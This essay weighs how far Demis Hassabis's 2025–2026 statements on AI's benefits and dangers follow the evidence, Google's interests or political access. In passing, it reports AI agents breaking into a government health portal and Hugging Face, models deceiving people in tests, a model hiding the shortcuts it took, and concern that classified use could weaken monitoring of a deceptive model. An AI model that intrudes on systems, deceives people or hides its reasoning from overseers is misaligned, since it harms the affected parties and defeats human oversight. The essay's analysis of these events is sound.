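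The claim about the galaxy is much harder to defend. In a 2025 interview with WIRED, he said that AGI should bring "maximum human flourishing, where we travel to the stars and colonize the galaxy", and added, "I think that will begin to happen in 2030." In *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"*, Wilkins (2025) treated 2030 as the date when the colonising starts. That reading is a little harsh, because "that" more naturally refers to the era of flourishing than to the colonising.

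But even the milder reading is more confident than his own forecast allowed. At the time, he gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving within five to ten years. If the era can't begin before AGI does, he should have given it at most a 50% chance of beginning by 2030, and probably less. The nearest star beyond the Sun is more than four light years away, and no one has travelled much farther than the Moon. The behaviour of AI models doesn't show when people will cross that distance.

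In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei (2024) gave good reasons for avoiding this kind of talk. He wrote that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they praise their technology, and that a "sci-fi" tone, including talk of space exploration, leads people to take the claims less seriously. Although he then described the benefits at length, his point still applies to Hassabis, whose remark about the galaxy makes it easier to dismiss what he says about drugs.

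### The foothills of the singularity

The "singularity" usually means a point at which AI systems improve themselves faster than people can understand or control. In January 2026 Hassabis told Bloomberg that talk of it was "very premature", disagreeing with Elon Musk, according to a summary in Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026). Four months later he said "We're at the foothills of the singularity" as he closed Google's annual developer conference.

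These statements don't strictly contradict each other, since someone in the foothills has not reached the summit. Hassabis also had reasons to change his emphasis. He told Albergotti that agents and coding tools had begun to work properly in 2026, and that AI was speeding up some areas of science and mathematics. But he defined the singularity as "the era that we're in", which would make the statement almost empty. Most listeners would have assumed the usual meaning, and he did not think the singularity had happened in that sense. In Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he described only "soft self-improvement", in which coding agents make human engineers more productive.

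Hassabis had chosen the phrase for its effect. He told Albergotti that he and his colleagues had "debated it back and forth", and he told Axios that some of his terms were "a little bit provocative" because he wanted governments, economists and the public to prepare with more urgency. This is an unusually direct admission that he considered what his words would make people do, as well as whether they fit the evidence.

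It also complicates his image as someone who avoids drama. He was willing to be provocative about how large the change would be, hoping this would make people take the dangers more seriously, but he was less provocative about the dangers themselves.

### Ten times the Industrial Revolution

Hassabis's favourite way to quantify AI's effects is to compare them with the Industrial Revolution. In August 2025 he told the Guardian that the change would be "10 times bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and maybe 10 times faster" (Crouse, 2025, *AI Will Be ’10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution,’*). At the India AI Impact Summit in 2026 he introduced the comparison with "If I were to try and quantify", and said the change would "probably" unfold in a decade rather than a century, according to Finviz. He used it again on a podcast in April and at Stanford, and in July he wrote "perhaps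 10x of the Industrial Revolution at 10x the speed".

One way to test the slogan is to turn it into a growth rate. Suppose it means that living standards rise 50-fold in ten years. The annual growth rate *g* then has to satisfy

(1 + *g*)¹⁰ = 50,

which gives about 48% a year. The 50 comes out if the Industrial Revolution made people five times richer and AI multiplies incomes by ten times as much.

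Whether five is the right starting figure depends on the dates. Clancy (2026), in *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?*, puts British growth per person at about 0.07% a year between 1252 and 1652, and at about 1.02% from 1850 to 1913. At the later rate, incomes rise about 2.8-fold in a century and take nearly 160 years to rise fivefold. Hassabis compares his decade with a century, so a fivefold rise is probably too generous to the Industrial Revolution. Using a century at 1.02% instead, his slogan could mean several things:

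| Meaning of the slogan | Rise in income in ten years | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| The same gain, ten times as fast | 2.8-fold | 11% |
| A gain ten times as large, in a tenth of the time | 19-fold | 34% |
| Ten Industrial Revolutions, each building on the last | 25,000-fold | 176% |

The last row is absurd, but it is close to the wording of The Decoder's headline, *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*. The 50-fold reading falls between the second and third rows.

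So 48% is a fair way to test what Hassabis's words could mean, but he did not predict that figure. He speaks of "impact", which includes upheaval as well as income, and he has not said that living standards will rise 50-fold. He also hedges. Still, he told the podcast that he "sometimes quantif[ies]" AGI this way, and he chose a comparison whose economic effects historians have measured. If the two tens don't stand for any quantity, they only make the claim of an enormous impact seem more precise than it is.

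Economists who expect rapid progress in AI doubt even the mildest row of the table. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) think an explosion in AI's capabilities is already under way, but consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5% as a better baseline, which would make an economy about one and a half times as large after a decade. Amodei has suggested 10 to 15%, and only the first row of the table falls within that range.

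Clancy doubts the comparison with the Industrial Revolution. Before it, average growth was so close to zero that a year with ten times the average was fairly common, whereas such a year today would be extraordinary. He estimates that an acceleration equally large relative to the normal ups and downs of its period would raise growth in the richest economies today to only about 2.8% a year. The Industrial Revolution therefore gives much weaker support to forecasts of explosive growth than the popular comparison implies, though AI may differ from steam engines and could raise growth by more than that.

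Hassabis treats disagreement about AI's economic effects differently from disagreement about catastrophe. When experts disagree about catastrophe, he says that nobody knows and that a number would suggest too much precision. When economists were slow to accept how much AI would change society, he told Axios that they were "still not taking this seriously enough". He may have meant that they should prepare for upheaval, whatever its size. But Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes a split between the two groups that persisted even when they had incentives to find common ground. By Hassabis's own standard, that split is a reason to be less confident about the economic effects and to put fewer numbers on them.

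### Where he has been more careful than his rivals

Hassabis has a much better record of restraint on the timing of AGI. At Davos he said current systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI, Kahn (2026) reports in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*. He thought they might need one or two more breakthroughs, and said the missing pieces included better long-term memory and the ability to keep learning after training.

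Amodei told another Davos audience that AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year and reach "Nobel-level" research in several fields within two. Sam Altman had said AI was already starting to pass human level. Axios' *DeepMind CEO "surprised" OpenAI moved so fast on ads* (2026) reports that Hassabis called it "good news" that AGI was still five to ten years away. An executive who only wanted to make his products sound powerful would not have said this.

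But he was cautious only about when AGI would arrive. He thought his rivals' predicted dates were a few years too early, yet he expected AGI to outdo the Industrial Revolution tenfold. His strict definition of AGI explains part of the gap in dates. The gap also narrowed, since by May he thought 2029 was possible.

Hassabis was less careful in his dispute with Yann LeCun, where he showed the certainty he complains about in his peers. In December 2025 LeCun called the idea of general intelligence based on language models "complete BS" and "completely delusional", and Hassabis replied in public that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", according to The Decoder.

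Hassabis has a reasonable defence, because LeCun was ruling something out, and it usually takes less evidence to reject a claim of impossibility than to forecast success. But according to Stellar Moments, Hassabis himself gave transformers, the design behind today's language models, a 50/50 chance of reaching AGI without further breakthroughs. He could consistently say that language models would be an important part of AGI and that LeCun was wrong to write them off, but he had no grounds for certainty that they would be enough.

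### Warnings before and after the incidents

Hassabis began warning about losing control of AI when there was little direct evidence for the danger. At Davos, Amodei recalled that his company's early research on the problem was "very theoretical" and that the company had since documented more and more bad behaviour in its models. In 2023, Hassabis signed the extinction statement and told the Guardian that systems with planning and memory might become dangerous. He was partly right about what to watch for, since the agents that caused trouble in 2026 could carry out long plans.

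His tone was milder in November 2024, when he and James Manyika wrote in a commentary for Fortune (2024) that AI brought many challenges but that "with enough time and care, human ingenuity will solve them". They also thought people might be on the threshold of a golden age of discovery. Nothing had happened in the meantime to make the danger look smaller, so much of the difference is probably due to the occasion, since the earlier warning came before a safety summit and the commentary was about scientific progress.

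He went further in the Bloomberg interview of 20 January 2026. Emily Chang asked whether he would advocate a pause if every other AI company agreed to one, so that regulation and society could catch up. "I think so," he answered, and repeated his old hope that scientists would take the last steps to AGI together. New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces his reply along with the journalist Robert Wright's objection that this was easy to say, since nobody expected the other companies to agree. Hassabis had also said that a pause by one company, or even by the whole West, would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards.

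On stage at Davos, he suggested that "a slightly slower pace" might be good, though it would require coordination. (The World Economic Forum's transcript also attributes the closing line "I would prefer that" to him, but dig.watch attributes the sentiment to Amodei, so the earlier remark is more reliable evidence of his view.) When he spoke, models had deceived people in tests, but the serious incidents of 2026 had not yet happened.

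In April Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was so good at hacking. Epoch AI (2026), in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was less certain of a practical gain in finding them. Hassabis told Axios in May that Mythos was "probably a good warning shot across the bow", because it had caught businesses and governments unprepared. He said work on safety "needs to be accelerated". His response was proportionate to a model that had shown a dangerous ability without causing a disaster.

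In June an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health data portal, but the government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Other OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face that summer during an evaluation. Hassabis raised the possibility of a coordinated slowdown in his July essay, before the public knew the full extent of these incidents.

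On 12 September he went further and endorsed a rival's call to slow down. That morning, Amodei had published an essay arguing that companies needed to "pace" the development of frontier models and warning that rogue agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. Hassabis wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward", although the details needed work (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

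This was a bigger change than the polite wording suggests. Amodei proposed that democracies slow down only as much as their lead over China allowed, so his plan could start without the worldwide agreement that Hassabis had thought necessary in January. But Hassabis endorsed a direction without a timetable, so his statement did not commit Google to a particular delay. He also did not repeat the forecast about the internet.

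He was more specific at a summit in Dublin on 14 October. He called the year's hacking incidents "early warning shots" and said bigger ones could arrive within a year or two if security didn't catch up, according to The News International's *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* (2026). He also said today's systems were not yet powerful enough to cause major damage. This was the closest he came to discussing dangers as he discusses benefits, with a date and a condition, and he did so without exaggerating what had already happened.

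On 1 December Hassabis reposted a statement by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, who had warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human instruction. Hassabis called AI governance very important and supported human oversight and safety standards that change with the technology, according to Sina's *谷歌DeepMind哈萨比斯力挺英国首相，呼吁全球共管AI风险* (2026). He had already called for most of this in July, so the repost shows continued support for regulation more than greater worry.

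### What the order of events can show

The sequence fits the idea that Hassabis follows the evidence. He warned about certain abilities, they appeared, agents misused them, and he asked for stronger measures. But other things changed over the same months:

| | January 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Models had deceived people in tests | Mythos had shown its hacking ability, and agents had broken into outside systems |
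| Rivals | Amodei wanted more time but thought competition abroad prevented a slowdown | Amodei, Musk and Altman all backed slower development |
| Politics | Washington favoured speed | Washington was divided, with midterm elections seven weeks away |
| Google's position | Near the top of the model rankings | Struggling to keep up with OpenAI and Anthropic |

Hassabis was the last of the four laboratory leaders to speak on 12 September. Musk supported Amodei within an hour, Altman did so within three, and Hassabis posted at seven in the evening, nine hours after the essay appeared. He may have wanted time to read the 3,800-word essay carefully. But by then silence would have left Google as the only one of the four not to back a slower pace, so his endorsement reveals less than if he had spoken first.

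A little arithmetic shows how much less. Suppose a leader who followed only the evidence would have endorsed the essay with a probability of 80%, and one who followed only his rivals with a probability of 90%. Someone who thought the two explanations equally likely beforehand should afterwards give the first a probability of

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.9) = 47%.

They would have learned almost nothing. The numbers are invented, but any similar pair would give a similar result.

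His rivals' statements don't prove that he was copying them either. In May Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote that slowing AI down "would likely be a good thing" if people could coordinate it (Clark 2026, *Import AI 458*). Hassabis had said much the same in January. He also spoke of the singularity's foothills five months before Clark told a meeting of the International Monetary Fund that the singularity had begun (Clark 2026, *Import AI 477*). Quite possibly, they were all reacting to the same models, which they could see before the public did.

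Politicians disagreed about whether to limit AI. Berkowitz describes legislators begging the Speaker of the House to keep Congress in session to deal with AI, and suggests that accepting limits might have been the industry's only way to avoid harsher ones. But Smith (2026), in *Roundup #88*, lists the Trump administration among the main opponents of a slowdown, because it feared for economic growth. Hassabis had spent months trying to persuade officials in that administration to create his standards body. Endorsing Amodei may have pleased Congress, but it also risked annoying those officials.

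Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma* (2026) credited Hassabis in February with a recovery at Google that had led OpenAI to declare a "code red". He was open to a pause when Google was doing well and again when it was behind. That counts slightly against the theory that he wanted only to hold back faster rivals, although a company can gain from a pause in either position, by keeping its lead or by catching up.

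He risked little with the January remark, because he was answering a hypothetical question about a pause he didn't expect. That weakens what would otherwise be the best evidence of independent judgement, since he made the remark before the worst incidents and before his rivals united. He also doesn't say in any of these 2026 statements whether the incidents have changed his view of the chance of catastrophe. He asked for more action, but he might have done so because the danger had grown or because a solution had become politically possible.

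A quieter period would better test whether Hassabis follows the evidence. Rising evidence of danger and rising pressure both push a speaker towards stronger warnings, but if security improved while politicians and rival companies stayed alarmed, the evidence would weaken and the pressure would remain. In Dublin, Hassabis gave a period of a year or two. If it passes without bigger incidents even though security has not caught up, someone who follows the evidence should say that the danger was less immediate than he thought.

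## Whether the restraint protects Google's reputation

Rivals, politicians and the harm that blunt words might do to him or to Google could all change what Hassabis says, even if the evidence stays the same. The reputational explanation of his restraint is that he would describe the danger more strongly if doing so could not hurt him or his company. Suppose speaking bluntly became less risky for him, for example because he retired, while the evidence stayed the same. He would become blunter if he had been managing a reputation, but not if he had only been cautious.

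People who suspect Hassabis of protecting a reputation may mean different things. He might be protecting Google's products, since customers, investors and courts could react badly to hearing that Gemini's successors may kill everyone. He might be protecting his standing as a scientist, which would suffer if he predicted something his peers found silly. Or he might want governments to keep listening to him.

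Wanting access to governments isn't obviously selfish. If an official would end a meeting at the word "extinction" but might agree to test models for biological risks, a speaker who cared only about safety could reasonably leave the word out. Access is therefore a third explanation, beside caution and self-interest. Each kind of protection predicts something that caution about evidence does not:

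| What he protects | What we should expect to see |
|---|---|
| Google's products | The company withholds unfavourable findings and lobbies against the kind of rules its leaders praise |
| His standing as a scientist | He avoids any claim, hopeful or frightening, that other scientists might mock |
| Access to governments | He speaks more softly in public than in private, and more softly when the people in power dislike warnings |

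### Research that DeepMind held back

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The newspaper cited seven current and former employees, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Some papers now had to wait six months, and researchers needed several approvals. Three former scientists said the company was reluctant to release studies that could help competitors or that showed Gemini's weaknesses compared with rivals such as GPT-4, according to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025).

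DeepMind replied that it was still committed to publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to research. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, adds that the embargo applied to strategically sensitive papers on generative AI.

If the former scientists are right, DeepMind did what the product explanation predicts. Withholding unfavourable studies can seriously mislead readers even if every published paper is accurate. Suppose a laboratory completes 100 studies of its model and 30 are unfavourable. If it withholds half of those 30, readers see 15 unfavourable studies out of 85, or 18% instead of 30%. Readers who matched their confidence to the published evidence would then be too confident in the model.

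DeepMind also held back work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. That doesn't fit a company that only wanted to look better than its competitors. Perhaps DeepMind wanted to avoid a public quarrel in which each laboratory attacked the other's products. Whatever the reason, the public learned less about the flaws in both laboratories' models.

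Publishing less has a respectable safety argument behind it, because a paper that explains how to build a more capable model helps everyone in the race. But that argument applies to methods, and it gives little reason to hide a model's weaknesses. In *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, Albergotti (2026) reports that Hassabis instead cited commercial pressure. Hassabis said in January 2026 that it meant some research "can't be shared quite as openly anymore", which he called a shame but understandable. He deserves some credit for this, since an executive mainly guarding his image would have been tempted to say the secrecy was for safety.

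The secrecy probably hurt DeepMind's scientific reputation somewhat. Zeki Data, a firm that tracks where researchers work, looked at newly hired researchers and advanced engineers across Europe, the Middle East and Africa. DeepMind's share of them was 49% in 2022–23 but only 18.6% three years later. Zeki's researchers thought the publication rules might have made DeepMind less attractive to people who wanted to do open science, although Nolan also reports that competitors were offering enormous pay. Hassabis would have had good reason to resist the rules if he had cared most about his standing among scientists, but whoever made the decision seems to have cared more about Google's products.

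Google has also published findings that made it look bad. In October 2026 it described how a mistake in its training had taught a model to take shortcuts without mentioning them. Outsiders would not otherwise have known about the mistake.

### The safety documents for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which it normally reports on safety tests. At the White House in 2023, Google had agreed to publish reports on major new models more powerful than existing ones, according to Fortune (2025). At a 2024 summit hosted by Britain and South Korea, it also promised to report publicly on its models' abilities and risks, and to say whether outsiders such as government institutes had helped test them.

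Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, said that the release was "experimental" and that Google had already run safety tests. But TIME reported that days earlier Google had given the model to all of its free users, hundreds of millions of people. A short model card appeared after 22 days. Details of specific tests followed on 28 April and showed "significant" but not yet dangerous progress in areas including hacking.

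That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter calling the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, published the letter. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reports that the signatories wanted Google to treat a model as deployed once the public could use it, to publish safety reports on a set timetable, and to name the outsiders who had tested each model. One of them, the Bishop of Oxford, compared Google to a car maker that asks the public for feedback when the brakes fail. In 2023, Hassabis had made much the same complaint about other people, saying the public were the industry's guinea pigs.

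A Google DeepMind spokesperson answered that the company was keeping its commitments and that its models, including this one, went through "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". Google told TIME that it had shared the model with UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, only after the release. Most readers would assume from the spokesperson's statement that the institute had checked the model before then.

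The spokesperson's statement is literally true but leaves a better impression than the facts do, so it is good evidence that Google was managing its reputation. It is weaker evidence about Hassabis, because no one has reported that he wrote it.

The delay looks more like haste than concealment, because the tests contained nothing very embarrassing when Google published them. Other companies were also slow. OpenAI took 22 days to publish a safety report for its Deep Research tool, and xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and had still published no report for it in August. PauseAI's British director said the group had singled out Google because DeepMind's headquarters are in London. Google did better in 2026, publishing a long safety report for Gemini 4 Argon at about the time of its general release.

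### Lobbying and safety grades

If Google were protecting its products, it would also support regulation in speeches and oppose it in legislatures, and there is some evidence that it does. Google objected to SB 1047, a California bill that would have required the developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies, including some from Google DeepMind, signed a letter supporting the bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024.

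In March 2025 Google asked the Trump administration for a federal law that would override state rules on frontier AI. It also argued that developers often can't control how customers use a model and shouldn't be liable when customers misuse it. A single national standard would be easier to follow than fifty state ones, and an AI catastrophe would not stop at a state border. But no federal standard existed or was close to passing, so overriding the states could have left companies with hardly any rules.

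SB 1047 was in one respect milder than what Hassabis proposed in July 2026. The bill did not require a model to pass a government-backed test before release, and he wants the new standards body to require one eventually. Google may have come to think that the danger was greater, or it may have objected to California making the rules more than to the rules themselves. His plan would also place the same burden on Google's rivals, and Google could afford the tests more easily than most of them. Still, if Google had simply wanted to avoid regulation, it would have had no reason to let its most famous scientist campaign for a regulator.

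Lobbying is also evidence about Google as a company rather than about Hassabis, who never ran its policy department. He could believe everything in his essay while colleagues in Sacramento lobbied against a bill he might privately have accepted.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, publishes an AI Safety Index in which outside experts grade the leading companies. In December 2025 they gave Google DeepMind a C, up from a C minus in July, and gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C plus each. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent existential catastrophe. After the July edition, Google DeepMind complained that such reports left out some of its safety work. It responded to the December edition by saying it would keep improving safety and governance as its models became more capable.

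These grades depend partly on what companies disclose, so a laboratory that does good work in private can score badly. They also measure conduct, which is only indirect evidence of why someone speaks calmly. Google's grade was close to those of two rivals whose chief executives have spoken about the danger in quite different tones.

### Weapons, from the sale of DeepMind to the Pentagon contract

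The most damaging evidence about Hassabis's commitments concerns military work. Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety as a research scientist at Google DeepMind, writes in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* (2026) that Hassabis has said the 2014 agreement to sell DeepMind to Google barred the use of the laboratory's technology for "military or intelligence purposes". The founders reportedly also made an independent ethics board a condition of the sale. Andreas Kirsch, another of the laboratory's scientists, says the board met once, informally, in 2015, and that the company then effectively abandoned it.

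In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract, then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. The same year Hassabis, Legg and DeepMind signed a Future of Life Institute pledge to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision.

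On 4 February 2025 Hassabis and James Manyika announced new principles that no longer excluded weapons or surveillance. Hassabis defended the change a week later in Paris, in an interview for Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025). He argued that Google's abstaining mattered less now that capable models were available from many companies and countries. He also said democratic values were under threat, so Google had a duty to help where it was particularly able to, for instance with defences against cyberattacks and biological weapons. The benefits of any project would have to "substantially outweigh the risks of harm". He still opposed lethal autonomous weapons, though he noted that some countries were building them. He was "very comfortable" that Google had the right committees and senior people to weigh such decisions.

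A year later the Pentagon began pressing AI companies to accept "all lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to give up its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the government labelled it a supply-chain risk. OpenAI and xAI signed agreements with the Pentagon.

Turner tried to stop Google from signing too. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) describes the petition he organised to Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, which about 250 colleagues signed. He also wrote a 25-page proposal for contracts Google could accept. It ruled out targeting without human control and the untargeted profiling of people. A seven-member review body chosen by the chief scientist would advise on contracts and could delay each one for up to ten days. Management could overrule the body, but would have to tell the company's AI staff in a yearly report.

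Turner sent the proposal directly to Hassabis on 1 April 2026, and Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They referred him to more junior colleagues, who liked it but said a decision would take months. The senior staff never gave him an answer.

Google signed the Pentagon contract on 27 April, hours after more than 600 employees had publicly asked Pichai to refuse, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. The contract states that Google's AI "is not intended for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Legal experts told Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. One of them, Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, said Google would also have to remove technical safeguards that prevented a lawful use the government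 wanted. He thought OpenAI's contract looked stricter, but OpenAI had published only a small part of it.

Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the US military. It could also point out that Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had accepted similar terms, and that the government had punished the one laboratory that refused.

Some of the staff who objected were in a weak position. Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* reports that Google fired more than two dozen employees in 2024 who had protested against a contract with Israel. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a group in the London office began a campaign for a union in May. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through a British conciliation service. Turner left on 9 June. Dean left in August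 to found a company, and Turner, who had criticised him for staying, wrote that nothing public connected Dean's departure with the Pentagon contract.

### What the military record shows

Hassabis's point about availability is serious. If the Pentagon can buy a similar model from half a dozen companies, Google's refusal would do little to keep AI out of weapons. That supports selling to the Pentagon, but it doesn't explain why Google accepted limits that nobody can enforce. Hassabis also promised to weigh benefits against harms, but Google can't do that if the work is secret and the company doesn't know what the military is using Gemini for.

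It is less clear that the contract broke the 2018 pledge. A DeepMind researcher who opposed the deal told Nolan that models like Gemini are still too slow and too large to run inside a drone. The researcher mainly feared the precedent the deal would set for later systems. Turner thinks that supplying unrestricted AI to a military that wants autonomous weapons amounts to supporting their development. He acknowledges, though, that Google withdrew from bidding for a drone contract after an ethics review.

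Hassabis's description of the change is much harder to defend. He told Axios that "our values and our intent has not changed", and according to Turner he said in another interview that "nothing's changed about our principles". Yet Google had deleted two explicit prohibitions, and he had put his name to the announcement. People may revise a promise when circumstances change, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine persuaded many Europeans to think differently about military technology, but someone who revises a promise should say so. Hassabis instead chose words that made Google's conduct look more consistent than it was.

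The episode shows that Google's voluntary commitments can fail when an important customer wants something else. This matters for cautious optimism, which depends on developers building safeguards and maintaining them under pressure. Google also wrote its Frontier Safety Framework and can rewrite it, so someone who watched the weapons exclusion disappear has a reason to trust the framework less, even if Google is sincere about it.

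Giving way on a weapons contract shows much less about how Hassabis talks about catastrophe, because a person can do that and still honestly believe that nobody knows the odds of extinction. A more alarmed tone doesn't make leaders keep their promises either. Amodei speaks more urgently than Hassabis, and his company held out, but Altman signed the same extinction statement as both of them, and OpenAI took the Pentagon's contract.

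The contract does bear on catastrophic risk in one practical way, because it may make Gemini harder to monitor. Turner argues that Google's case for the safety of its models relies heavily on people reading the models' written reasoning for signs of deception. Google's staff can't do this on a classified network, which is cut off from the company, and the military may have nobody trained to do it. A deceptive model would then have weak oversight and access to powerful people. Turner is partly guessing about how the Pentagon runs Gemini, and the military could train its own monitors. But his worry follows from what Shah and Dragan say about the value of readable reasoning, and Hassabis doesn't seem to have answered it publicly.

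### The attempt to free DeepMind from Google

The best evidence against a purely reputational explanation is what Hassabis did in private before most people had heard of him. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby tells the story in *The Infinity Machine* (2026). Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) reports that DeepMind's founders spent three years after the sale to Google trying to leave the company, and that Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, pledged $1 billion to the effort. Hassabis wanted a separate legal structure with a partly independent board, so that Google's need for profit would not control any AGI the laboratory built, but Pichai refused.

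This would be a strange way to protect Google's products, because it brought Hassabis no public credit at the time and risked his relationship with the company that paid for his research. His interest in safety also predates anything he had to protect. In *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*, Mallaby told Mounk that Hassabis and Legg met at a lecture on the subject before DeepMind existed.

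A founder may also want independence because he likes to be in charge. *Book review*, a LessWrong forum discussion of Mallaby's book, describes Hassabis as a man who sees himself as a pure scientist hoping to understand reality better than Newton and Einstein did, but who also identifies with Ender Wiggin, the fictional boy on whom the outcome of a war between species depends. Someone with that self-image could sincerely fear AGI in Google's hands and be less worried about it in his own. An independent board would have limited him too, though, which is some evidence that he wanted more than personal control.

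When the plan failed, Hassabis changed his mind about what makes a laboratory safe. He told Mallaby that he had first wanted safety to be "trustless", meaning it would not depend on anyone's good character. He later put that effort "into creating real trust" with Google's leaders, so that he would be involved when a safety question came up. He had also come to doubt that a board would do the right thing "when it came to the crunch".

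Turner replies that an insider faces the same pressure as a board and also has company shares and friendships to lose. He asks what Hassabis's position achieved in April 2026, when Google accepted a contract with no binding limits. Hassabis may have prevented something worse, but outsiders can't check. The main weakness of relying on trust is that they can't tell an executive who quietly wins most arguments from one who has stopped arguing.

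By July 2026 Hassabis was again asking for a structure that would not depend on trust, this time outside Google. A standards body with compulsory tests could keep Gemini off the American market, and a coordinated slowdown would bind Google along with everyone else. These proposals are evidence against the product explanation, but weaker evidence than his private effort. A company gives up much less by supporting rules that also bind its competitors than by supporting rules that bind only itself.

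### Public and private words

Private remarks franker than his public ones would show that Hassabis was softening his warnings. The few private remarks available are mostly about other subjects, and they match what he said in public. TechSpot reports that he told staff at an internal meeting in January 2026 that he was comfortable with Google's national security work and that it made sense to support elected governments in cybersecurity and biosecurity. He had told Axios nearly the same thing a year earlier.

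The clearest private record of Hassabis's views on the dangers of AGI is that he spent three years trying to remove his laboratory from Google's control, presumably because he thought that control was a problem. He did not make that case publicly during the negotiations, so his public statements left out a worry serious enough for him to act on. Confidentiality explains only part of this gap, because he could have spoken more freely once the negotiations were over. However, the gap concerns who should control AGI, and it doesn't show that he privately thinks catastrophe is likely.

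People who leave Google tend to speak more strongly. Hinton resigned in 2023 so that he could discuss the dangers without considering the effect on the company, and he now puts the risk at 10 to 20 percent. Irving, a former DeepMind employee, puts it at about 50 percent. Google's employees may be holding back, but it is equally possible that the most worried people are the most likely to leave. In that case, we can't infer from their departures what the others would say if they were free to speak.

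Google evidently doesn't silence everyone who stays. In July 2026 Legg and Dragan signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement in which 1,386 employees of AI companies warned of "a real risk" that AI could advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI research. Matthew Rahtz, an engineer at Google, added in a personal comment that avoiding "catastrophic harms from AGI" would take much better coordination. Hassabis's essay of the same month used neither "catastrophe" nor "extinction". If his senior colleagues could be that direct without losing their jobs, Google's commercial interests don't fully explain why he wasn't, although a chief executive's words, unlike an engineer's, can move a share price.

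Concern for his scientific standing doesn't explain his restraint well either. It would explain his contempt for p(doom) figures, but it should also have stopped him from talking about colonising the galaxy, which is the sort of claim other scientists mock. By 2026, warning about extinction carried little professional risk, since Hinton and Bengio, two of the most respected scientists in the field, had been doing so for years.

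A desire for access to governments fits the timing better. In May 2023, when the British and American governments were eager to hear about extreme risks, Hassabis signed a statement with "extinction" in its first line. In July 2026 the evidence of danger was stronger, but he was trying to persuade an administration that had little patience for such talk, and he left the word out. If he had been guided by caution about evidence, we would expect him to have avoided the word in 2023 and used it in 2026. This comparison rests on only two documents, one of which he signed but didn't write, so it is suggestive at best.

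Even if access is the right explanation, it is hard to separate from Google's interests. The government Hassabis hoped would create a standards body also buys Gemini for its military and has taken Google to court over its monopolies. An executive who avoids annoying Washington will say much the same things whether his concern is AI safety or the company. The two motives would lead to different responses if the administration wanted a measure that was good for Google but made AI more dangerous. The Pentagon contract may have been such a measure, if Turner is right about the monitoring, and Hassabis did not publicly oppose it.
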